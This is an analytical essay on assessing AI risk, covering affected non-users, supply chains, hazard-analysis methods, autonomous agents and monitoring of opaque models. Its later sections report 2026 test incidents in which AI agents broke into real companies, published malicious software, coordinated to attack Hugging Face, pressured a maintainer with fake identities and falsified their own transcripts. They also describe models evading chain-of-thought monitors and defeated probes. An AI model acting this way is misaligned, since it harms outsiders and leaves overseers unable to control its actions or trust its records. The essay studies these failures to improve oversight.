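Developers could also start from what a system can do and list its possible misuses. Researchers have published several catalogues of AI harms to help with this, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. A general-purpose system's capabilities depend partly on its instructions and on the tools and software that others connect to it, which the developer may never see.

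### People who never use the system

A bank has a file on every loan applicant, but the developer of an assistant has no file on the people whose CVs recruiters paste into it, the people it falsely describes as criminals, or the women whose faces users put into fake intimate images. These people have no account and never agreed to any terms, and some will never learn that an AI system was involved. A developer that relies on customer complaints will therefore not hear from them. A recruiter, for example, may be satisfied with a tool that rejects good applicants, because the recruiter never finds out how good they were.

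Standards do ask assessors to look beyond users. Ziosi and colleagues cite one that requires organisations to identify groups that a system affects indirectly, and another that extends the list to civil society organisations and society at large. But it is hard to identify specific people to consult from "society at large". Amsterdam could consult a council of benefit recipients because it knew whom its welfare model would score. Nobody could assemble an equivalent council for a general-purpose assistant, since its members would have to represent job applicants, pupils, patients, authors and anyone else a future use might affect.

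A developer can consult trade unions or disability groups instead, and there is some evidence that this produces fairer and more realistic definitions of the problem. But consultation reaches only groups that someone has already thought of and that have an organisation to represent them. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for involving affected people remain limited or little used, and list turning consultation into action as an open problem.

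The people a system affects are easier to consult closer to where it is used. An employer that uses an AI assistant in hiring knows who has applied and can tell them about the assistant, though the employer may know very little about the assistant itself.

### Who knows what along the supply chain

Reed and colleagues add the recipient to the chain of developer, deployer and user. The recipient experiences the AI's action but has no part in producing it. In hiring, the deployer might be a software company that builds a language model into a recruitment product, with an employer as the user and the applicant as the recipient.

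The developer knows the model's limitations and the ways it tends to fail, but not how others will use it. The employer knows best how it will use the product and what would happen if the product failed, but may never hear about weaknesses the developer has already found. The deployer comes between them and adapts the model to the setting where harm may occur, but is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. One chain may include several deployers.

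Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the risks built into a product may stay hidden from the business that uses it:

- Companies in the chain keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons.
- A company may not know that it has created a risk.
- The risk may come from the way several companies' technologies interact, and so appear only once the product is in use.

A law can force companies to disclose what they know, but disclosure doesn't help with risks that no company knows of. Risks that come from interactions between parts of a system are especially easy to miss, because each part may work as designed. Suppose a developer trains its model to always give an answer, and a deployer's software cuts off long CVs to save money. Neither choice looks dangerous by itself, but together they produce confident scores based on incomplete CVs, which harms applicants with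 the longest careers most.

To find such a problem, someone has to test the finished product and know what is in it. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list the components a system depends on or to divide responsibility for the points where they connect. Government cybersecurity agencies have proposed an "AI bill of materials", similar to a list of ingredients.

Dividing the blame between developer and deployer afterwards is also hard. Wang and colleagues compare AI with manufacturing, where a US legal doctrine generally makes the supplier of a component liable only if the component itself is defective or the supplier substantially helped build it into the product. The doctrine assumes that a court can tell the component from the product. A deployer that trains a model further changes the model itself, and nobody can then separate the developer's work from the deployer's.

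Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the system primarily responsible, but would also give duties to others in the supply chain according to their contribution, knowledge and control. This is fairer than making that business responsible for everything, but it doesn't settle who should carry out the assessment.

### Assessing uses instead of models

One answer is to assess each use of the model instead of the model itself. An employer that screens applicants with an AI assistant knows what the assistant is used for and who applied. It can define a wrong rejection and say roughly how much harm one does. For the employer, the assistant is a narrow tool, so the terms of the risk sum have values again, or at least as many of them do as in the Amsterdam case.

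Engler (2022) made an early version of this argument in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had proposed that developers of general-purpose models meet requirements on risk management and accuracy. Engler replied that good design could not guarantee safety or fairness across so many uses. The same language model might be used to search legal documents, write advertisements, grade essays or detect abusive speech, and no change to the model could settle whether any of those products should exist.

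Engler wanted developers that sell models for high-risk uses to hand over the model and documentation of its data and training. The company building the product could then test the model freely inside that product, and would bear full responsibility for the result. One company would therefore have both knowledge of the model and control over it. As Engler expected, developers would resist, because renting out access brings in steady income and protects their intellectual property. The proposal also depends on the company being able to understand the model once it has a copy. This is doubtful for a small deployer, since even the developer's own staff cannot fully explain the model's behaviour.

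Wang and colleagues argue that one set of rules can cover narrow predictive tools, such as those for hiring, lending or renting, because they all help to make decisions about people and so raise similar concerns about fairness and due process. General-purpose models have no such common function. Using one to write children's stories raises questions about suitable content, while using one to write software may introduce security holes. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and Wang and colleagues think that rules based on such features will be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

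A Californian bill, S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm before releasing it. Wang and colleagues object to this requirement because they doubt that testing a model before release can show what harm it will do. Harm, they argue, depends on how people use the model and on the organisations around it, which a developer cannot see at that stage.

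Developers have an interest in rules that fall on their customers, and one of the paper's four authors, Solon Barocas, works at Microsoft Research. The paper still says developers should not be exempt from responsibility for harm further down the chain, since they are few, powerful and control the core components.

The argument is convincing for uses with an identifiable owner, such as hiring and lending. But the owner still has to admit to the use, and employers in New York could largely decide for themselves whether the hiring law covered them.

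### Flaws shared by every product built on one model

If many products depend on the same model, a flaw in that model can affect all of them without being visible in any one. Suppose 2,000 employers screen applicants with products built on one model. Each receives applications from 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men a year, and the model wrongly rejects 12% of the women and 10% of the men. An average employer wrongly rejects 12 women and 10 men, but the numbers vary by chance, and at more than a third of the employers women do no worse than men. Across all the employers, the model wrongly rejects about 4,000 more women than men each year.

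A developer that tested the model on 20,000 CVs from each sex would see the gap clearly. Wang and colleagues could fairly object that the test might not resemble any employer's instructions or idea of a good candidate. A regulator could avoid that problem by pooling results from employers, but it would need to know which model each product contains, and the chain has no standard way of recording that.

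Shared models can also change who bears the harm. If five employers use unrelated tools that each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and the errors are independent, all five will reject the same good applicant only once in 100,000 cases. If the five tools instead rely on one model that judges each applicant the same way every time, all five will reject the same 10% of good applicants, who may then struggle to find work anywhere. Each employer's own assessment would show a 10% error rate in both situations.

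A deployer may be able to compensate for a flaw in its own product, but only the developer can correct it for everyone at once. The AI Act partly reflects this in its definition of "systemic risk", which refers to risks that can spread "at scale across the value chain". But the definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A much weaker model could also be biased in ranking CVs, so the definition may not cover that bias.

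### Harms that belong to no single use

Some harms have no deployer or employer to assess them. Engler calls one group "proliferation harms", which include fake pornography, harassment and disinformation from people who are not running a business and would never file an assessment. He conceded that handing models to more companies would not prevent these harms and would probably make them slightly worse. He thought no rule about models could prevent them, because people can adapt even a well-designed model for malicious purposes. He looked instead to measures such as content moderation by online platforms.

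Wang and colleagues are more willing to regulate the technology itself, but only as a last resort and under three conditions. Rules about uses must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question; the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of regulating the technology must outweigh the costs. Fake intimate images are one candidate, because anyone can make them cheaply and immediately, and they are difficult to remove afterwards. A law could require image generators to include filters that block such images of real people, though people have found ways around the filters built so far.

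For the harder case of biological weapons, Wang and colleagues recommend tracing every step from a harmful intention to an attack and identifying existing obstacles other than AI regulation. A person with dangerous instructions still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so screening orders for biological materials may protect people regardless of which model wrote the instructions. That protection would weaken if a model found a route that used materials nobody controls. An assessor therefore has to determine which barriers a model weakens, but doesn't need to list every use of the model.

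A regulator applying the three conditions still has to estimate harm. It must show that a harm is plausible and that preventing it is worth the cost, which requires some estimate of the harm's probability. Wang and colleagues accept that catastrophic harms have little or no history from which to calculate one. The conditions work well for fake images, which have already hurt many people, but much less well for the disasters that Wang and colleagues use to explain why such rules might be necessary.

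The European Union now regulates both uses and models. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Enforcement of the rules for models began on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

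This division makes sense, because an employer can examine its own hiring but cannot judge whether the model behind its software would help someone build a weapon. The fundamental rights duty fits the division less well, because whether a model discriminates depends so much on who uses it and for what. Developers also have little official guidance on how to assess any of these risks. By October 2026 the European Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models, and was referring developers to a code of practice instead.

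## Autonomous systems and actions nobody specified

An assessor who has settled on one use of a system still has to work out what could go wrong in it. Safety engineers do this with methods that turn a description of a machine into a list of hazards. Suppose, for example, that a bank uses simple software to chase overdue loans. Ten days after a missed payment, the software prints a letter stating the amount owed and posts it to the borrower's address on file.

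### How engineers list hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists every component of a system, writes down each way it can fail and traces what would follow. The bank's components include its payment records and its address file. If an address is out of date, a stranger may open the letter and learn about the debt. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

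A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from what each step of the design should do. A team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than", to each step. In a chemical plant, "more flow" might mean an overflowing tank. At the bank, "no letter" means a borrower learns of the debt only after fees have built up, and "more" could mean a demand for too much money.

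With a fault tree, the engineer picks an unwanted event and works back through its causes. Suppose the event is a letter that reveals a debt to a stranger. It happens if the address is out of date (2% of letters) and the bank's check for changed addresses misses this (5% of the time), or if the software swaps two addresses (0.05% of letters). The engineer multiplies the probabilities of causes that must occur together and adds those of alternatives:

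0.02 × 0.05 + 0.0005 = 0.0015

The bank should therefore expect about 15 such letters in every 10,000. Multiplying is correct only if the two causes are independent, and adding is a good approximation because both routes are rare. The estimate also leaves out any cause the engineer didn't think of.

Probabilistic risk assessment combines methods like these. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces its rise to the Apollo space programme. In nuclear power, engineers use it to find sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and to estimate how likely each sequence is.

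FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees all need a design specific enough that someone can identify departures from it. The letter software has such a design, because a letter with the right sum should go to the right person on the tenth day. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a power network, which engineers can divide into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates. A neural network has no parts whose failure rates engineers could combine in this way. An AI system can also find ways to fail that its designers did not include in any diagram, so the probability of failure may change while the system is running.

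### When the system chooses the means

Suppose the bank replaces the letter software with an AI agent and tells it to recover as much overdue money as possible. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which the human user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. The agent could write letters or offer instalments. It could also ring borrowers every evening, contact their employers, or recruit another AI agent to trace people who have moved.

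None of these actions departs from the design, because the design doesn't specify how to recover the money. The guide word "other than" covers them all, but it doesn't help the team think of them. They can also happen without anything breaking. Contacting employers might work very well, and a test that measured only the money recovered would count it as a success. Reed and colleagues list this among the risks of agents, which may put their user's aims ahead of the interests of others, such as customers. They also cite research on "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour changes as it has more interactions. A list of hazards drawn up at release could then go out of date even if nobody had changed the software.

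The assessor can still examine what the agent can reach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action space", the tools, permissions and systems available to it. An agent that acts alone but can only fill in a letter template is fairly easy to assess, while one with access to every customer account is much harder, even if it often stops to ask permission.

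Wisakanto and colleagues propose a broader version of this idea. An assessor goes through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do, and traces how each could lead to harm. The assessor also works backward from harms to the features that could cause them. This gives the assessor something to work through in order, in place of the missing parts list. The method still depends on knowing what the system can do, and Wisakanto and colleagues concede that no current method can completely guarantee safety.

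### Counting sequences and errors

An agent that has ten options at each of 20 steps can follow 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions. A computer that checked a billion sequences every second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

This number overstates the difficulty. It is based on all ten options remaining open whatever the agent did before, and it counts two sequences as different even if they differ only in the wording of a letter. Most of the sequences would probably be harmless. If the options at each step fell into only two kinds that differed in a way that mattered to anyone, there would be 2²⁰ sequences to check, or about a million. A rule against contacting anyone except the borrower would exclude many of those at once, but somebody would first have to realise that the agent might contact employers, neighbours or relatives. There are too many sequences to check each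 one separately, but it may still be possible to assess the agent in other ways.

The length of a task matters too. If the chance of an error at each step is p and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 0.1% chance of error per step has about a 10% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps and about a 63% chance in 1,000.

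Real errors are often not independent, because one wrong belief can spoil many later steps. If the agent makes the same number of errors overall but in clusters of ten, only about 10% of the 1,000-step tasks contain any error. Each of those tasks contains about ten errors, so fewer borrowers are harmed, but the harm to each is greater.

Agents can also notice mistakes and repair them. If an agent catches a share c of its errors before they do any harm, the formula becomes:

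P = 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

| Share of errors caught in time | Chance of at least one uncaught error in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |

An agent's ability to recover from its errors makes long tasks much safer if the errors are reversible. The agent can correct a draft, but it can't undo the disclosure once an employer has read a letter about an employee's debts.

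Because an agent can recover from errors, it also keeps going when simpler software would stop. If the letter software can't find an address, it reports an error and a person takes over. An agent tries other approaches, and once the obvious ones have failed, those left may include actions that nobody would have approved.

### Tests that reached real organisations

This happened repeatedly in 2026, during developers' tests of how well their models can attack computer systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

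Each test run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human input between the model's actions. People who use agents at work may intervene far more often.

In the case that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, after getting past several obstacles to opening an account there. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that 15 real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems, though it "did not even know the company existed" when it uploaded the package.

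Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then wrongly concluded that everything around it was simulated, and never revisited this conclusion. This was a clustered error, because one false belief led to a long series of harmful actions.

In its first report, in July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. This matters to an assessor because closing the internet connection would fix an operational failure but would not make the models less reckless.

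Other organisations had similar incidents:

- **OpenAI.** In July, models got out of what OpenAI (2026) called a "highly isolated" environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to their test.
- **Meta.** According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Meta model that had internet access by mistake exploited a weakness in an outside service.
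- **Google.** Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that a Gemini model broke into three companies in May. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real company.
- **The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).** AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in July 2026 in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of 122 runs. AISI had given them internet access deliberately.

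| Tester | What the tester had assumed | What went wrong | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The models could not reach the internet | The connection was open | Several organisations, including the security company, and the owners of other systems that ran the package |
| OpenAI | The models could reach neither the internet nor, in most tests, one another | The models found and used unknown flaws | Hugging Face and the holders of four accounts on other services |
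| Meta | The model could not reach the internet | The connection was open | One unnamed company |
| Google | The model could not reach the internet | The connection was open | Three companies |
| AISI | Internet access was an acceptable risk | Agents targeted outsiders | Open-source developers and other people the agents tried to contact |

The same company, Irregular, ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and it told reporters that the same problem caused all three. The cases are therefore less independent than they look, since one supplier's mistake exposed outsiders to models from three developers.

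### Why nobody had listed the people affected

The affected organisations had no part in the tests. The testers who believed their environments were sealed had in effect assumed zero exposure, meaning that even if a model did something dangerous, there would be nobody for it to harm. As Anthropic acknowledges, a test environment containing only fictional scenarios can appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion, so the testers could not have relied on complaints to learn of it.

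AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

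Traditional methods would have caught some of this. An FMEA of a test environment should list an open network connection as a fault, and Anthropic says that checking every connection beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The consequences would have been harder to predict. A weaker model might have done little with the same connection, so the severity of the fault depended on abilities that the test was meant to measure.

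OpenAI's case is more difficult because its models escaped through a flaw that neither the company nor the software's maker knew about. An assessor could still have written "isolation fails, cause unknown" and asked who would then be exposed. The answer is practically anyone with a system online, so the assessor would have had nobody in particular to consult. But that risk would have been a good reason to watch the tests as they ran, and AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

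All of these models had been told to attack something, and most of the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means. Google's model stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often a bank's debt-collection agent would go wrong. They are better evidence that a list of affected people may be incomplete, since even the narrow goal of finding a hidden piece of data led agents to people whom nobody had connected with the task.

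### Agents that interact

OpenAI had intended most of its agents to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, then exchanged discoveries, divided up work and took on one another's goals. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated this way and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

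The messages could make an agent less cautious. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and it paused. OpenAI reports that another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. In AISI's tests, too, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

Testing one agent on its own would have revealed none of this. Testing every combination is impractical, since 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs and many more groups of three or more. Looking for places where agents could leave messages may be more useful, though OpenAI's agents found one in a service meant to supply software packages.

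Agents can also cause trouble together without communicating. Reed and colleagues warn that agents at different firms, trained on overlapping data and built on similar models, may converge on the same strategy. If many banks' agents decided to sell the same asset at once, its price could collapse, even if each bank had assessed its own agent and found the sale reasonable. Their claim that herding could be stronger and faster among agents than among humans is more convincing than their claim that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional. The second claim is an overstatement, because depositors who rush to withdraw their money from a failing bank haven't conspired to do so.

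It also points out that many firms depend on a few cloud and model providers, so a single failure could stop all their agents at once. Assessing these risks requires someone who can look across firms. The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests of the financial system by the end of 2026.

### The comparison with employees

One might object that employers have always given people goals and let them choose the means. A bank manages the risk from its human debt collectors by hiring carefully, training them, limiting what they can approve, checking some of their work and dismissing those who misbehave. On this view, the bank has never needed a complete list of what a collector might do, and it could manage an AI agent in much the same way.

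Reed and colleagues reply that agents are less predictable than employees because they don't reach decisions the way people do. They argue that an agent imitates causal reasoning and so may confuse correlation with causation. The bank's agent might find that borrowers who received evening calls repaid more often and start calling everyone in the evening, when staff had made those calls only to the borrowers most likely to pay. An agent developed elsewhere may also have a very different tolerance for risk from the firm using it, and the firm may struggle to detect or correct this. The firm also can't get a reliable account of why the agent acted as it did.

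None of these differences is absolute. People also confuse correlation with causation, and banks have lost fortunes to traders who hid their appetite for risk and lied about their reasons. But employers can leave a lot unsaid. Most debt collectors, for example, know without being told that they shouldn't invent a false identity to pressure a borrower. Anthropic makes a similar comparison, writing that a human participant who had gone to the same lengths as its model to publish the package would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise. Employees also have jobs and reputations to lose. And one employee's bad judgment usually affects only their own work, whereas a firm may run hundreds of copies of an agent that all make the same mistake.

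The comparison does support limits on authority. An employer who lets a clerk spend no more than €500 doesn't need to foresee what the clerk will buy. Similarly, a bank can make its agent able to contact only borrowers, and AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access instead of allowing it by default. But such limits don't prevent harm that can be done within them. A clerk could spend €500 on an advertisement naming people in debt. Limits on an agent also have to withstand the agent's own attempts to bypass them, and OpenAI's did not. Reed and colleagues warn that training by reward may encourage agents to get around monitoring and restrictions that interfere with their goals.

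### What human approval restores

Requiring a person to approve each action before it takes effect would solve much of the problem. Nobody would have to foresee that the bank's agent might write to an employer, as long as a reviewer read the letter and refused to send it.

This worked in AISI's case, where the malicious code needed a human maintainer's approval and the maintainer refused it despite pressure from the agent's fake identities. The maintainer worked on the software project, not for the tester, and AISI admits that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance. In Anthropic's case, by contrast, 15 systems ran the package before the repository's automatic security measures removed it.

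Having a person approve every action is slow. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 actions would take a reviewer at a bank more than eight hours, which could cancel the benefit of automating the work. Firms can require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, but then someone has to decide in advance which actions those are. A reviewer who sees one action at a time may also miss the combined effect of several. Looking up where a borrower works and posting a letter to a business address each seem harmless, but together they could reveal the borrower's debt to an employer.

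When an agent makes many requests, approval can become a formality. If 0.1% of its actions are wrong, a reviewer sees 999 sound requests for every bad one, so approving without reading is nearly always correct. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades agents by their autonomy and places those that need human approval at a level called T2. It points out that if reviewers approve everything without scrutiny, the agent's real autonomy is higher, perhaps T3, regardless of the firm's policy. How well approval works depends on the reviewer's workload, the design of the screen, familiarity and time.

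The earlier formula also applies to reviewers, with c as the share of errors they catch. If a reviewer who used to catch 90% of errors now catches 50%, the chance that at least one error gets through in 1,000 steps rises from 10% to 39%.

Reed and colleagues hold the firm using the AI responsible for preventing this through training and organisational processes. They add that oversight is meaningful only if reviewers can see what the system is doing and have the expertise, authority and practical capacity to intervene. For agents that act alone and call a person only when something goes wrong, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring the handover, including how long the person takes to gain competent control and what the agent does in the meantime.

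Automated reviewers could keep up with the agents, but they can make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. These monitors caught the other incidents. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

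A firm can check whether human approval is working by recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request. But a low rejection rate could mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewers are inattentive. *Agent Reliability Profiles* also describes a more direct test, in which the firm mixes wrong requests in with the real ones, blocks them before they take effect, and counts how many the reviewers notice. If reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the bank could put 70% into the formula and get a 26% chance of an uncaught error in 1,000 steps. That estimate might be too low, because the firm can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and reviewers may be worse at spotting others.

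## Opaque models and what tests can show

Planted errors test the human reviewers, but testing the agent itself is harder. A good result is reassuring only if there is some reason to expect the agent to behave the same way in actual use. For most machines, that reason comes from knowing how they work, but assessors often don't know how an AI model works.

### Why a system may be opaque

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) traces opacity to secrecy, lack of expertise, and machine-learning methods that even specialists cannot follow, each of which needs a different remedy.

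| Source of opacity | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A vendor knows how its hiring tool weighs experience but won't tell employers | Compulsory disclosure, or confidential access for inspectors |
| Lack of expertise | An employer receives the tool's full documentation but can't interpret it | Training, hired specialists or clearer documents |
| Unreadable model | The vendor's own engineers can't say why the tool ranked one applicant above another | Research into how models work |

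Amsterdam largely avoided these problems with Smart Check, because it owned the code, employed people who understood it and had chosen a type of model whose scores they could trace. A language model can remain opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone may examine it, though Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that this takes serious computing power. On its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a site for research into the inner workings of models, Anthropic writes of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Developers can see every number in a model and every calculation it performs, but they have no theory for predicting from those numbers what the model will do.

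### Bridges and samples of behaviour

Engineers do have such a theory for bridges. Suppose a steel hanger supporting part of a road has a cross-section of 2,000 square millimetres and carries a load of 200,000 newtons. Dividing load by area gives a stress of 100 newtons per square millimetre. If the steel starts to deform permanently at 350 newtons per square millimetre, the hanger could carry three and a half times the load before that happens. The same calculation works for any load, so engineers don't have to test the bridge with every possible lorry.

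This kind of assessment can fail too. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, because wind made the deck twist in a way its designers had not considered. But engineers could then study the mechanism and check later designs for it.

The only general way to find out how a language model will respond to a request is to run it on that request. Each run tests one case, and there is no rule for inferring the results of untested cases from the tested ones. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, but a debt-collection agent that behaves well with debts of €500 and €5,000 may still misbehave over €1,000 if that borrower's file includes an employer's telephone number.

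Assessors therefore rely on samples. If they choose test cases at random from the cases the system will handle, statistics can tell them roughly how often it will go wrong. The result holds only for the kind of cases they sampled. Suppose a bank tests its agent on past cases, 5% of which involve borrowers who have just lost their jobs. The agent makes mistakes in 10% of those cases and in 0.5% of the others, so its overall error rate is about 1%. Then a recession raises the share of newly unemployed borrowers to 30%:

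0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 0.5% = 3.35%

The error rate has more than tripled, although the agent hasn't changed. A bank that had recorded the two rates separately could have predicted this. But if the agent later gains access to a messaging service it didn't have in the test, the bank has no earlier rate to use in the calculation. Knowing something about why the agent acts as it does might help the bank estimate one, and researchers have tried to get this knowledge in several ways.

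### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research studies a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Researchers look for patterns that correlate with a concept, such as "this request is harmful". They can then strengthen or weaken a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is better evidence than correlation alone.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain whole models by breaking them into understandable components. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to pay off within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proven difficult. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on such translations, but the team doesn't consider them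 reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

Some researchers are less cautious. At Goodfire, an interpretability company, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a network, are predictable and that people can describe them briefly. A companion essay extends the claim to most neurons in models with trillions of parameters, though Henry notes that the company calls its audits "preliminary".

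If Goodfire is right, its finding is something like knowing the strength of the steel in a bridge. A bridge engineer also has equations for combining the parts, but nobody has equivalent equations that use millions of neuron descriptions to predict whether an agent will phone someone's employer.

An assessor may not need a full forecast. A probe is a small detector that checks a model's activations for one concept, such as deception, and can raise an alarm while the model is working. It doesn't rely on what the model writes, but it works only if someone has chosen the right concept and that concept looks the same inside the model in new conditions. Henry, who builds probes, cites a 2021 study in which a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to stand for one simple concept until the researchers tried a different dataset. He also cites an experiment that reduced a probe's detection rate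 to zero, although the attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

Investigators may also lack evidence from inside a model when they need it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research investigated, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. By Henry's count, METR's 91-page report never uses the word "interpretability". The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

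### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another model can read this text for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers at several AI companies and institutes, recommends the method but calls it imperfect and possibly fragile.

There is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps monitors catch misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, finds that monitors which read the reasoning catch more than monitors which see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. A developer can sometimes replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which is equally capable and easier to monitor but uses more computing power. OpenAI also believes its current monitor would have alerted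 staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, had it been running.

A model's written reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured faithfulness by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured answer C. If a model switched to C when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are now old, and short questions are a hard case for monitoring written reasoning because a model can answer them without much of it. A model that must plan a long attack has more need to write down its steps.

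Training can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An assessor who counted only the open admissions would have reported a great improvement. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI researchers had seen a similar effect in a deliberate experiment, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). When they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. They too advised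 developers against putting strong pressure on written reasoning.

Newer models also seem to rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's system card for those models, says that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects that reasoning monitors will soon have little value where they matter most, but concedes that for now they can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they are also given the model's actions.

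*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 25 expert interviews for the UK's AI Security Institute, takes a milder version of this view. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) summarises it as warning that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

An agent may also tamper with the record. In the Hugging Face case, agents looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications. All were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones.

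### Asking the model to explain itself

The simplest way to investigate why a model did something is to ask it. But its answer is another output of the same model, and may depend more on what the model has learned about how people explain such actions than on the process that led to the action.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one, rather than the method it had used.

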